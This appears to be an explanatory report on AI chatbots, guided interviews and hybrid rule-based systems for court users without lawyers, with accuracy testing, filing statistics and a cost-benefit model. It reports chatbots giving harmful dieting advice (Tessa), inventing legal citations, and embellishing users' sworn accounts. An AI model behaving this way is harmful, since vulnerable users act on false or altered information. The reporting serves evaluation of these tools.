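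To test accuracy, the team wrote 91 questions that people might ask about probate, such as which form to use to transfer a dead relative's car. Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, describes how team members put each question to AVA, recorded the reply and judged whether it was accurate and clear. LawDroid then adjusted the system, and the team tested it again. A person had to review every reply, which took too long with 91 questions, so the court cut the list to 16 (the podcast gives 15). The team kept some questions AVA had got wrong, some complicated ones and some basic ones the team expected people to ask often.

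LawDroid's founder estimated that the computing cost 11 cents for 20 questions under one set-up, so 10,000 questions would cost about $55. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each answer, checking one run of the 91 questions takes more than seven and a half hours, and the team has to repeat the check after each change to the model or its instructions.

If AVA had answered all 16 questions correctly, the upper limit on its error rate would still have been about 17 per cent, by the formula for tests with no errors. For 91 questions the limit would be about 3 per cent. These limits assume a random sample of users' questions, but the team chose its own. It included questions that AVA had already failed, which made the test harder than everyday use, but it also adjusted the system until AVA passed them, which made the test easier. The true error rate could be higher or lower than a score on either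 list suggests.

The short list is better suited to checking whether something that worked has stopped working, though it is fairly weak even for that. If an update made AVA wrong on 5 per cent of questions like those on the list, a test of 16 questions would miss the problem 44 per cent of the time, while a test of 91 would miss it about 1 per cent of the time. The team expects to keep running such checks as suppliers release new models and retire old ones.

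Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, had said that AVA needed to be completely accurate because people would act on its answers. She later told NBC News that the court had wanted to replicate what its staff do for callers, but was "not confident that the bots can work in that fashion" because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. AVA went public in January 2026 with a narrower job, which the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* sets out:

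- It answers only questions about probate in Alaska, and only from the court's own web pages.
- Each answer links to the pages it relied on, and the court tells users to check them.
- It doesn't give legal advice, predict results, review documents or file anything.
- Users must read and accept some information before they start, and must not enter personal, private or financial details.
- The court keeps transcripts, which staff may review to improve the answers.

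The ban on personal details protects grieving families' privacy, but someone who follows it strictly may leave out facts that determine the right probate procedure, such as what the dead person owned and who survives them. AVA can explain the options, but that person then has to choose among them alone. In Bean's medical trial, people given a chatbot's suggestions were bad at choosing among them. The court's staff could still use a short guided interview for choosing the form, and leave AVA to explain terms and answer questions that nobody predicted.

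### Tessa and the upgrade that changed it

A chatbot can also become unsafe after its developers have tested it properly. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to people at risk of an eating disorder. Psychologists had written its replies in advance. In a randomised trial with about 700 women, those who used Tessa became less preoccupied with their weight and shape than those on a waiting list.

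In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had herself had an eating disorder, tried Tessa and published what it told her. It recommended losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. The charity took Tessa offline. Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, said it had added a generative AI feature to answer questions in an upgrade the year before. The charity's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity about the change and that it would not have agreed.

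The trial had tested the scripted replies, so its results didn't apply to the new feature. A court that rents a scripted chatbot faces the same risk if the supplier can add a language model without asking. The harmful advice was ordinary dieting advice, so a grader who compared it with general health guidance might have marked it correct. It was harmful because it was given to people with eating disorders.

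### Which failures reach the news

Reporters and campaigners looked for wrong answers from MyCity and Tessa and published what they found. They had no reason to count the right answers, so their reports show how these tools failed but not how often. A chatbot that answers correctly for years rarely gets an article. Many wrong answers also go unreported, because a shop owner who refused cash on MyCity's advice may never have learned that this was illegal. News coverage could therefore overstate or understate how often chatbots give wrong answers.

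Alaska's experience suggests that careful testing can make a tool look worse, because an agency that tests more has more errors to disclose. The court spoke openly about errors it had found in AVA before the public could use it, and Court Leader's Advantage described the resulting coverage as more sceptical than supportive.

There may also be few official chatbots to report on. NBC News cites a Deloitte survey in which under 6 per cent of local government practitioners were prioritising AI to deliver services. Some cities have avoided the problem by not using language models. Los Angeles's chief information officer told Offenhartz that the city's chatbots did not use them and that staff closely curated the content. This describes the city's control over its chatbots but does not show how often they answer correctly.

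To publish a useful result, an agency would have lawyers from outside the project grade a random sample of real conversations. Alaska's court is well placed to do this because it has the transcripts and, according to its guidance for users, may work with outside organisations to audit AVA's answers and publish a report.

### Signs of AI writing in lawsuits

People also use general-purpose chatbots to write court documents. Researchers at Stanford University collected complaints, the documents that start lawsuits, from four state courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) reports that complaints with signs of AI-assisted writing rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of those examined in Santa Clara County in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that the share in San Francisco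 was also over a third and that the figures leave out debt collection cases.

The rise was steepest among people without lawyers. In Santa Clara, 19 per cent of self-represented litigants' complaints showed signs of AI in 2024, compared with 72 per cent in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). About a third of lawyers' complaints also showed signs of AI. A court deciding whether to offer a guided interview in a county like this should therefore assume that most people who sue without a lawyer already use a chatbot for at least some of the writing.

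These figures depend on software that detects AI writing, which works badly on legal documents because lawyers repeat standard phrases and use a narrow vocabulary. One detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. To justify their settings, the researchers collected nearly 1,000 filings that almost certainly involved AI because judges had found fake citations in them. They then estimated how many new complaints resembled those filings more than they resembled documents from before ChatGPT. The method may miss people who use AI carefully and rewrite its output, and the researchers describe their estimates as conservative.

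In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) ran a commercial AI detector on 200 randomly chosen federal court complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints filed before AI tools spread, 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. The sample leans towards cases with lawyers, which helps explain why the share is much lower than in Santa Clara.

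Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors wrongly flag people who write English as a second language and miss AI text that someone has paraphrased. One false alarm in 800 suggests that wrongful flagging was rare in these documents. But that check can't reveal missed AI text, so the 18 per cent is more likely to be too low than too high.

More people are also suing without a lawyer. For about two decades, self-represented litigants accounted for around 11 per cent of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. Shah and Levy found that the share had reached 16.8 per cent by the 2025 fiscal year. The growth came mainly in types of case where the plaintiff has to tell a clear story, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and hardly at all in patent cases. AI could explain this pattern, but everyone gained access to chatbots at about the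 same time, so Shah and Levy had no comparison group and don't claim to have proved the cause.

### Invented citations

Some court documents written with AI cite earlier decisions that don't exist, like the one ChatGPT invented in the comparison with JusticeBot. People without legal training often don't know how to check whether a decision is real. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiles him in the ABA Journal.

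The database held about 712 decisions from around the world when Bloomberg Government published *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, and roughly 90 per cent of them were from 2025. By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

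According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), self-represented litigants had filed about 60 per cent of the American documents in Charlotin's database as of June 2026, and lawyers had filed the rest. These shares don't show that people without lawyers are more careless, because they don't account for how many documents each group filed with AI's help.

The totals can't be used to calculate an error rate either. A case enters the database only if someone notices the false citation and a judge writes about it, and an overworked judge may ignore one. The totals would also have to be compared with a large number of cases, since self-represented plaintiffs alone started an average of about 6,400 federal cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release, and state courts handle far more. The count is best read as a minimum that rises both when people use more AI and when judges get better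 at spotting it.

The consequences vary. In a July 2025 Alberta case listed by Charlotin, the court disregarded a self-represented litigant's fabricated citations. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. According to TechSpot, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, warned in January 2026 that accuracy and honesty still matter in filings by people without lawyers. One of its judges also wrote that year that AI held "great promise" for access to justice.

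Guided interviews largely avoid fabricated citations, because any legal authority in the document comes from a template that a lawyer wrote. The lawyer can still cite a decision that a higher court has since overturned, but could cite a nonexistent one only by failing to look it up.

### Whether the filings succeed

The most direct evidence on results comes from *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a study of federal complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights cases and cases under various other statutes. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features common in AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that AI uses unusually often, and a varied vocabulary. He then flagged the complaints with high scores and compared them with the rest. The table covers complaints that people wrote after ChatGPT's release without using a court's standard form. The last three rows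 include only cases that had ended.

| Measure | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiffs appearing for the first time in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Plaintiffs with a fee waiver | 27.3% | 24.4% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Case dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a judgment for one side | 6.4% (3 of 47) | 8.4% (28 of 333) |

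The flagged complaints looked more like a lawyer's work, with over a third more citations, but judges dismissed them more often. The difference was 7.5 percentage points, or about 30 extra dismissals among 406 flagged cases, and is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in wins could easily be due to chance, since it is based on three victories. Fee waiver rates did not differ significantly either, so the study found no evidence that AI-like drafting is used mainly by the poorest plaintiffs.

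The chatbots may not have caused the extra dismissals. Some complaints filed before ChatGPT's release scored above the threshold, so the flagged group includes people who wrote without AI. People with weak claims may be more likely to use a chatbot, perhaps because a lawyer has turned them down. Flagged plaintiffs were also more often new to the courts.

Timing probably matters as well. Flagged complaints became more common over the period, so they were more recent on average. A recent case could appear in the comparison only if it had already ended, and judges dismiss most self-represented cases that end within six months. That would raise the dismissal rate for flagged complaints even if AI had no effect on anyone's chances.

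To deal with the timing problem, Shah and Levy compared only the first 180 days of each case and left out cases filed too recently to be followed for that long. Among self-represented cases that ended within that time, the mix of results barely changed after AI tools spread. Judges dismissed 63 per cent, compared with 60 per cent before. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 per cent and losses fell from 19 to 13 per cent, while wins stayed below 1 per cent. The comparison covers all self-represented plaintiffs, whether or not they used AI, so it could hide a modest effect on those who did.

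The number of cases matters as much as the mix. Settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900 by the second quarter of 2025, and dismissals from roughly 1,200 to more than 2,500. If chatbots caused much of that growth, they helped several hundred more people a quarter reach a settlement, and more than a thousand others file a case that a judge dismissed. Each of them paid a $405 filing fee unless a court waived it. Some of those who settled may have received very little, but court data don't usually record the terms.

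Courts also had more to read. Self-represented cases averaged 23.3 docket entries, such as motions and orders, in their first 180 days in mid-2025, up from 16.9 before AI. The average for cases with lawyers also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5. Because there were also more self-represented cases, their total number of docket entries was 158 per cent above its earlier average. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow who was not involved in the university's study, told Focal News that if AI helps people draft documents but not win, they will need to adjust their expectations of it.

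Cohen-Sasson's data also include complaints on the courts' standard forms, which ask for the facts under fixed headings. After ChatGPT's release, the share of complaints with AI-like writing rose by 4.3 percentage points among those on the forms and by 13.9 points among those drafted freely. Fixed headings leave less room for long legal arguments, though they may also make AI writing harder to detect. Comparing dismissal rates for the two kinds of complaint, among plaintiffs with similar claims, would help a court decide how strongly to steer people towards the form.

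## Systems that combine fixed rules with a language model

A court that steers people towards a standard form can also use a language model for part of the work. The errors that can still reach the user depend on which part the developers give the model.

| Where the model works | What it does | What can still go wrong for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the scenes, while staff write the tool | Drafts questions or rules, which people review before release | A drafting error that the reviewers missed, repeated for everyone |
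| At the entrance | Sorts a plain-language problem into a category | A correct form for the wrong problem |
| Inside one free-text field | Helps the user write an account | An exaggerated or altered account that the user signs |
| Between the user's words and the rules | Turns a message or phone call into answers | A correct calculation from a wrong fact |
| Beside a guided interview | Answers questions from the same court content | Two different answers to the same question |

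### Drafting the interview

Building a guided interview by hand is slow. One for Massachusetts tenants facing eviction took about a year and contains about 30,000 words of questions and settings, plus 13 document templates. Almost 800 Massachusetts forms had yet to be turned into guided interviews when Steenhuis, Colarusso and Willey (2023) tested whether OpenAI's GPT models could speed up the work at Suffolk University Law School in Boston. They describe the tests in *Weaving Pathways for Justice with GPT*.

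In one of the three approaches the researchers tried, the model questioned the user directly and checked each reply. It could reject "how is the weather today?" as a name, but checking every reply was expensive, and the researchers worried that the model would also reject unusual names and addresses. In another, the model drafted an interview from an existing form. On name-change forms from 12 jurisdictions, it recognised and wrote questions for 62 to 69 per cent of the fields overall, with 27 per cent on the worst form and 93 per cent on the best.

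They recommended a hybrid in which the school's authoring tool, the Assembly Line Weaver, supplies tested questions for common items such as names and addresses. The model drafts only the questions specific to the form, and a person edits the result.

Checkboxes caused the most trouble, because the system could match only 28 per cent of them with the related text. A draft that lost the checkboxes in item 5 of California's fee-waiver form, for example, would omit the applicant's choice of ground for the waiver. The model also treated ZIP codes as numbers, which removes the leading zero from those in Massachusetts. Some mislabelled fields led to wrong questions and then to a wrong series of screens. Steenhuis and colleagues therefore suggested that people review the draft twice, once before the field names are final and again before the questions are final. The Weaver did not write the rules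 for showing and hiding questions, so a person still had to specify, for example, that applicants who receive food stamps skip the questions about money.

Newer models can write such rules. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had models turn 26 American tax forms into code. Each model wrote a short function for each line of a form, working from the official instructions. The researchers ran the program on returns with known correct figures, and the model rewrote the functions that gave wrong figures. They then tested the program on other returns, written by accountants, that the model had not been given. The table gives the share of those returns that were entirely correct.

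| Model | Works out each return itself, with web search | Writes a program, without test runs | Writes a program and revises it after test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |

The last column comes from a standard method of revising programs. The researchers' own method, which repairs one line of the form at a time, also reached 100 per cent with GPT-6 but did worse with the two Claude models. With both methods, all three models did far better by writing and testing a program than by working out the returns themselves. The comparison is slightly loose because the percentages in the first column rise in steps of 2 points and the others in steps of 2.5, which suggests that the sets of returns were not identical. According to the paper, there were 51 unseen returns, so even a perfect score is consistent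 with an error rate of up to nearly 6 per cent.

A court would find this method harder to copy than a reader might expect from the scores. The researchers took their practice returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program with more than 16,000 lines of existing, human-written code. For a form that nobody has coded, staff would first have to write test cases with a correct answer for every line on it. The method also follows the form and its instructions instead of the statute, so it would repeat the mistake about veterans in California's fee-waiver form.

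Citations can help reviewers find such mistakes. In the commercial system that *Confidently Wrong* describes, a model drafts eligibility rules and cites the provision behind each one, and a separate program applies them. Software checks that each cited provision exists. If the model gives no valid citation, the system searches for the passage with the closest meaning. Reviewers should check the rules cited this way first, because the search can confuse similarly worded exceptions in the same statute.

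### Sorting problems at the entrance

People looking for legal help often can't name the kind of lawyer they need. Oregon State Bar staff answer about 100,000 inquiries a year to the bar's lawyer referral service. Steenhuis (2025), in *That's So FETCH*, describes a classifier called FETCH that takes a problem described in the person's own words and picks the two most likely categories from a list of 244. It combines the votes of three inexpensive language models, a keyword search, and an older machine-learning program. The bar uses FETCH in its online referral form, and the Virginia Legal Aid Society uses it for telephone intake.

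On 419 real requests, FETCH scored 97.37 per cent. For each request, it earned a full mark if one of its two suggestions matched the staff's category, and half a mark if only the broad area was right. GPT-5 alone scored 96.66 per cent, and the gap between the two is probably not a real difference. The keyword search scored 54.18 per cent. Staff had labelled about 300 of the requests only with one of 15 broad areas, so the score is better evidence of how well FETCH identifies the broad area than of how well it chooses among the 244 finer categories.

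FETCH missed 11 requests. Two were duplicates, and staff had probably mislabelled four of the other nine. Steenhuis counted only two as clear errors by the classifier. In one, someone who owed $10,000 after a car crash asked about payment plans, and FETCH suggested injury and property damage instead of debt. Steenhuis did not measure how often staff mislabel requests or whether people reached the right help sooner with FETCH.

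When FETCH is uncertain, it shows up to three follow-up questions. If someone types only "I am getting kicked out", for instance, it asks questions to find out whether this is an eviction. Steenhuis and Harvey (2026), in *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, tested these questions on 200 invented scenarios, each missing one fact that changed the right category. In one, a person has a painful knee, and the missing fact is that they injured it while stocking shelves at work, which makes it a workers' compensation case. Another language model played the applicant and revealed the fact only if a question called for it.

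FETCH asked a suitable question in 138 of the 200 scenarios (69 per cent). The answers led it to correct 18 wrong classifications and change 4 right ones to wrong ones. It both asked a suitable question and ended with the category that fitted the full story in 90 scenarios (45 per cent). The researchers deliberately made the scenarios tricky, so FETCH should do better on ordinary requests. But real applicants might ignore a question or answer a different one, which the simulated applicants didn't do.

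FETCH failed some scenarios because it did not ask about the hidden fact. When that fact was domestic violence, it asked in only 2 of 20 scenarios. This has a simple remedy. Experts recommend asking about violence in every family law intake, so a program can show a fixed set of screening questions whenever the category is family law. Steenhuis and Harvey are considering such a set. Better questions would not help in other scenarios, where FETCH got the fact but did not use it. It chose workers' compensation in 14 of 19 cases even after being told that the injured person was a contractor or off duty.

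Their work also suggests caution about using one model to grade another. After two rounds of changes to the instructions, a language model passed 90 per cent of the follow-up questions, up from 83 per cent. But an experienced intake lawyer who compared 146 pairs preferred the first round's questions 79 times and the second round's 64 times, and usually liked neither. The bar's staff reported clearer and more relevant questions after the researchers replaced a small model, GPT-5-nano, with the larger GPT-5, at a cost of about $300 a year. The Boston Bar Association's *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools* describes Lake Merritt, a free tool in which a lawyer writes the expected results and a second AI scores answers against them. The lawyer's list gives the grader a clearer standard, but lawyers should still read a sample of its scores.

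For Missouri's legal aid intake tool, Steenhuis and Westermann wrote ordinary code to check where applicants live and whether they meet the conditions in the federal statute. The language model only compares the applicant's story with each office's current priorities. The applicant sees a tentative answer, such as "you probably qualify", along with the office's telephone number. People discouraged by a wrong answer can still apply, though some will probably give up.

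The opening questions of a guided interview can catch some sorting errors, as the fee-waiver table does by sending guardians to a different form. An interview that people reach through a classifier should therefore start with questions that check for these errors.

### Help with one written answer

Free-text boxes are the part of a guided interview where users get the least help. People in Washington State who want a court order against domestic violence can use an interview on LawHelp Interactive, but halfway through they reach an empty box for their story. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2025) proposes a button beside the box that opens a chat. The chat would draw on the person's earlier answers, ask about gaps and draft text for the box. The rest of the interview would stay the same.

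The researchers tested the idea on five flawed drafts of each of three kinds of document. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o compared each draft with written requirements and prompted for whatever was missing. The researchers wrote the replies, and the model then produced a corrected text.

| Document | What the requirements fixed | Questions covered everything missing | Corrected text met the requirements | Text had no invented facts |
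|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter about a problem in a rented flat | Content and tone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Contract of sale | A list of items to include | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Employment contract | Exact wording, with five blanks | 100% | 20% | 100% |

The employment contract was a template with five blanks. Four took details such as names and salary, and the fifth determined whether to include a section on seminar days. The model asked for everything it needed, but also asked about points the template had already settled, such as the number of seminar days and the start date. It then often changed wording that should have stayed fixed, by adding a date or altering a number. In one contract it also handled the optional section incorrectly.

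Document assembly avoids this problem because the software fills in the blanks and leaves the other words unchanged. The 20 per cent score is a good reason to let ordinary software complete the template and use the model only for text that goes into a blank. The scores are rough, though, because each document had five drafts, so each draft counts for 20 percentage points. Newer models may also follow templates better.

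The researchers counted a fact as invented only if it was entirely new. When one draft mentioned that a water leak had ruined a computer, the model's version described the computer as "an essential item for both my personal and professional activities" and added that the loss had caused financial harm and inconvenience. These additions are probably harmless in a letter to a landlord but riskier in a sworn statement, because the other side could ask about the professional activities, and a wrong answer would cast doubt on the rest of the account.

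Lauritsen and Westermann suggest showing the user the draft and asking, "Does this seem accurate and complete?" People may well approve a version that sounds better than their own, so a stronger check would highlight each detail they did not supply and ask about it separately. On LawHelp Interactive, a legal aid lawyer or other advocate can also review a user's answers before the document is final. Lauritsen and Westermann expect objections that such help amounts to practising law or coaching a witness, which courts would have to decide.

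### Turning a conversation into answers

A model can also collect the facts while ordinary code applies the law. Suppose the woman who needs a fee waiver writes that she earns $1,569 every two weeks before tax and takes home $1,338, and that she lives with her son and a roommate who pays his own way. The system could work like this:

1. The model fills in a fixed list of answers covering pay, pay period, household and public benefits. She hasn't mentioned benefits, so it records "not stated".
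2. The program asks a prewritten question about anything not stated. It shows her the nine listed benefits, and she ticks none.
3. The program displays what it has recorded, and she confirms or corrects it.
4. The code works out her monthly income as 1,569 × 26 ÷ 12, or $3,399.50, compares it with the limit of $3,606.67 for two people, and marks box 5b.

The program has to treat "not stated" differently from "no". Otherwise, an applicant who forgot to mention food stamps would lose the easiest ground for a waiver.

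The code cannot tell whether the model has read her message correctly. The table shows three ways of misreading the income figure.

| What the model records | Monthly income | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| $1,569 every two weeks (correct) | $3,399.50 | Marks box 5b |
| $1,569 every week | $6,799.00 | Sends her to the basic-needs ground, where a judge has discretion |
| $1,569 every month | $1,569.00 | Marks box 5b, with less than half her real income |
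| $1,338 every two weeks, her take-home pay | $2,899.00 | Marks box 5b, with income after tax instead of before |

Two of the three misreadings lead to the right box, so a test that checked only the final result would miss them, even though she would still sign a false figure under penalty of perjury. Testers therefore need to compare each extracted answer with the user's message.

Tax research gives the clearest measurement of how much this arrangement improves accuracy. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* used 100 invented cases, each asking how much tax someone owed. People had already turned the relevant statutes into code that solves every case if it receives the right facts. Working alone, GPT-5 got 76 answers right to the nearest dollar and 24 wrong. When GPT-5 only translated the facts into input for the code, with five similar cases as examples, the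 system got 86 right and 9 wrong and gave no answer to the other 5. The older GPT-4.1 improved from 48 right to 87.

The gain depended on having the rules coded in advance. When GPT-5 had to write both the rules and the facts as code for each case, it got only 53 right. Running the version with prewritten rules twice and accepting an answer only if both runs agreed reduced wrong answers from 9 to 6, but increased unanswered cases from 5 to 10. In the six cases that were still wrong, the model made the same mistake twice, so repeated runs can't replace asking the user.

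Spoken answers are harder to process. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) describes a telephone system for enrolling low-income mothers in a health programme in rural India, where many women cannot read a form. Software transcribes the caller's Hindi, and a language model extracts the answers. Fixed rules check them and choose the next question, which a second model puts into natural speech. GPT-5.5 extracted the answers correctly 99.8 per cent of the time from perfect transcripts, but only 85 to 90 per cent of the fields in the finished forms were right when the system used real recordings, some of them noisy. The exact figure depended on the transcription software.

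Across the 11 models the researchers tested, the median loss from using real speech was between 7 and 14 percentage points, and one model lost 41. The combination they chose for transcription and extraction got 92.5 per cent of fields right, which means nearly one wrong field per 12-field form on average. An error can also lead to the wrong later questions, because those depend on whether the caller is pregnant.

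The fixed rules repaired some errors. When one model kept returning numbers as text, the rules converted them, which raised its score from 96 per cent of answers to 100 per cent of fields on perfect transcripts. The rules also reject a telephone number that doesn't have ten digits, but they accept a ten-digit number with one digit wrong, just as the fee-waiver code accepts a weekly wage of $1,569.

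These systems probably do worse on actual calls than in these tests, which used scripted answers. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which covers filling in forms from patients' calls, notes that people spread an answer over several turns and sometimes contradict or correct it later. A system that keeps the first figure it hears will miss those corrections.

### What users can confirm

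Dalmia and colleagues think wider use of their system will require a way to confirm or correct the recorded answers. A confirmation step works best for errors the user can recognise. The woman knows she doesn't earn $6,799 a month, but she might accept $2,899 because it looks like her take-home pay. She will also confirm a household of three if she believes the roommate counts.

Confirmation can therefore remove many of the model's mistakes but not the user's own misunderstandings. Better wording helps with both. The screen could show "You are paid $1,569 every two weeks, before tax is taken out" beside her original sentence. For the household, it could list each person and ask whether she supports them or they support her, and the code could then count the household.

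None of these studies measured how many wrong answers users notice. A deployer could measure this by showing users a deliberate mistake during testing and counting how many correct it. Users may do poorly, as French law graduates did when they checked code with a planted error. Pay and family are more familiar subjects than tax code, but someone who has already answered many questions may press "Yes" without reading.

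### Buttons and a chat on the same content

The Litigant Portal, a tool from the American non-profit Free Law Project, offers both guided interviews and an AI chat. According to Free Law Project's *How the Litigant Portal Works*, people first learn about their legal situation, either by choosing a subject such as eviction or name change from a list or by describing their problem to the chat, which can also read uploaded documents. They then prepare their papers in a guided interview, by hand or with a second AI tool. Finally, the portal shows deadlines, courthouse hours and sources of legal help. Each court supplies its own content, which both the subject list and the chat use.

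With shared content, staff have to correct a wrong deadline only once, but until they do, it can mislead people on both paths. The model behind the chat can also misapply a correct page or misread the date on an uploaded notice. The form-filling tool carries over what the user told the chat, which saves people from repeating themselves but would also copy a misread date into the form unless they could check it first.

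A court could run the same test cases through the buttons and the chat, and have staff check every case where the answers differ. According to Free Law Project's *Litigant Portal*, the portal's software has an open-source licence, so outsiders can inspect it. That helps them audit the button path, but they can still only test a sample of the chat's possible answers.

The project invited its first courts to apply in March 2026 (Jessica Frank, *The Litigant Portal Is Looking for Its First Court Partners*, 2026). By October, Frank's *A Summer of Site Visits* (2026) had described work on the decision trees with courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota, but it reported no results from users.

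The visits changed the content. In Phoenix, more than ten experts spent most of a workday on the decision tree for traffic tickets, which starts with a choice between attending driving school, paying the fine and contesting the ticket. They replaced "guilty" with "responsible", the word Arizona courts use in these cases. They also added a route for people who have lost the ticket, which turned out to be a common starting point. A test of the original tree's rules might not have revealed either problem.

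Once the portal is in use, courts could record which path each person took, whether they switched, and whether the clerk accepted their form. People who choose the chat may have more complicated problems than those who choose the buttons, so a fair comparison would require randomizing which path the portal shows first.

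## When to choose a constrained workflow

Free Law Project's portal lets each user choose between buttons and a chat, but most deployers have to make that choice when they decide what to build. A constrained workflow is either a guided interview or a combined system in which a language model does only a limited job, such as sorting problems or extracting answers, within fixed rules.

### Three positions

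Court officials tend to think first about the harm a mistake could do. In *When courts meet GenAI*, Butler (2026) reports on a panel that included Stacey Marz of the Alaska courts and Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation. Butler explains that court processes depend on rules and deadlines, so a mistake can mean a missed date or the wrong document, and people without legal experience may not notice when an answer leaves out a step. *How to Harness AI for Justice* (2024), by a law professor, a law librarian and a judge, gives the example of someone who follows incorrect guidance on answering a lawsuit and loses by default.

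Marz's team tried to write a traffic-light guide to safe and risky uses of AI for the public. They gave up after several drafts, partly because the same use could be low risk in one context and high risk in another. The court decided to train clerks, librarians and self-help staff to talk with people who bring AI drafts to the counter. *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026) reports that Los Angeles Superior Court held back a family law chatbot that was only 60 per cent accurate and had no access to the facts of users' cases.

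The officials' argument is strongest for deadlines, where there is one right answer and a wrong one can end the case. It is weaker as a general argument for fixed rules, because they also produce wrong answers. Pennsylvania's screener, for example, rejected every family entitled to help with child care. The argument also does not account for the people whom a safer but narrower tool turns away.

*Scaling Justice* (Markovich, 2026) argues that evaluators should compare a tool with the help people would realistically have otherwise, which is often none. Demetrios Karis, who teaches user experience at Bentley University, told Markovich that withholding today's AI tools is like withholding life-saving medicine because of its side effects, and that "doing nothing is not a neutral choice". Katherine Alteneder, a former director of the Self-Represented Litigation Network, said that regulation cannot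 stop people from using these tools.

Markovich runs an association for companies that make legal technology for the public, but the point about alternatives is still sound. The comparison with medicine is less convincing, because regulators approve medicines after trials and no trial of a legal chatbot has reported results. In Bean's medical trial, the chatbots did not improve people's choice of care. Markovich also quotes Claudia Johnson of Western Washington University, who asks what error rate is acceptable for vulnerable users and warns that organisations can be liable for mistakes they know about and don't correct.

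The third position is that regulators should loosen the rules on who may practise law and developers should put AI inside guided programs. *AI, UPL, & A2J* (Glesner Fines, 2025) proposes combining the expertise in document assembly programs with the easy access of generative AI. Lawyers and technologists would check the tool's quality while building it, and nonlawyers could help the public use it. Bednarz and colleagues want regulators to treat tools made for legal problems differently from general-purpose chatbots. They argue that judges have to choose between well-designed tools and the unvetted ones litigants already use.

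Building a tool for legal use doesn't make it accurate, however. New York built MyCity to explain city rules, and it got basic ones wrong. Markovich reports that general-purpose models now routinely outperform expensive legal chatbots from a year or two ago. Bednarz and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence yet on how users of purpose-built tools fare. Anyone deploying such a tool therefore has to test it against the general chatbot people would otherwise use.

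### A worked example with invented numbers

A hypothetical example helps compare the first two positions. Suppose 1,000 people need an answer. A guided interview covers 600 and gives 2 per cent of those a wrong answer. An open-ended chatbot answers all 1,000 and gets 10 per cent wrong. The interview produces 588 right answers and 12 wrong ones, while the chatbot produces 900 right and 100 wrong.

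Let *g* be what a right answer gains someone compared with no answer, and *c* what a wrong answer costs them compared with no answer. The chatbot does more good overall if

900*g* − 100*c* > 588*g* − 12*c*,

which simplifies to 312*g* > 88*c*, or

*c*/*g* < 312/88 ≈ 3.5.

So the chatbot is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 3.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The next table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

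| Change | Interview: right / wrong | Chatbot: right / wrong | Chatbot is better if *c*/*g* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 588 / 12 | 900 / 100 | 3.5 |
| Interview covers 300 people | 294 / 6 | 900 / 100 | 6.4 |
| Interview covers 900 people | 882 / 18 | 900 / 100 | 0.2 |
| Chatbot gets 5% wrong | 588 / 12 | 950 / 50 | 9.5 |
| Chatbot gets 20% wrong | 588 / 12 | 800 / 200 | 1.1 |
| Interview gets 10% wrong | 540 / 60 | 900 / 100 | 9.0 |

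Once the interview covers 919 people, it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the chatbot, so it is the better choice however harmful a mistake would be. People who give up partway reduce the interview's coverage. If half of the 600 leave before the end, the interview helps about as many people as one that covers 300.

The error rates should count the wrong answers that users end up believing or filing, including those caused by their own misunderstandings. If 30 per cent of chatbot users and 10 per cent of interview users finish with a wrong answer, the threshold falls from 3.5 to about 0.7.

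The harm from a wrong answer also depends on what the person would have done without the tool. A chatbot that gives a tenant the wrong deadline may do her little harm if she would otherwise have ignored the court papers and lost by default. But if she would have phoned the court, she loses a case she might have defended. A deployer therefore needs to know what its users would otherwise do.

So far the example assumes that the 400 people outside the interview's coverage get nothing. If the interview instead passes them to the chatbot, and the chatbot gets 10 per cent of their answers wrong, the two tools together give 948 right answers and 52 wrong ones. That is more right answers and fewer wrong ones than if everyone used the chatbot. It is also better than offering only the interview, if a wrong answer does less than nine times as much harm as a right answer does good.

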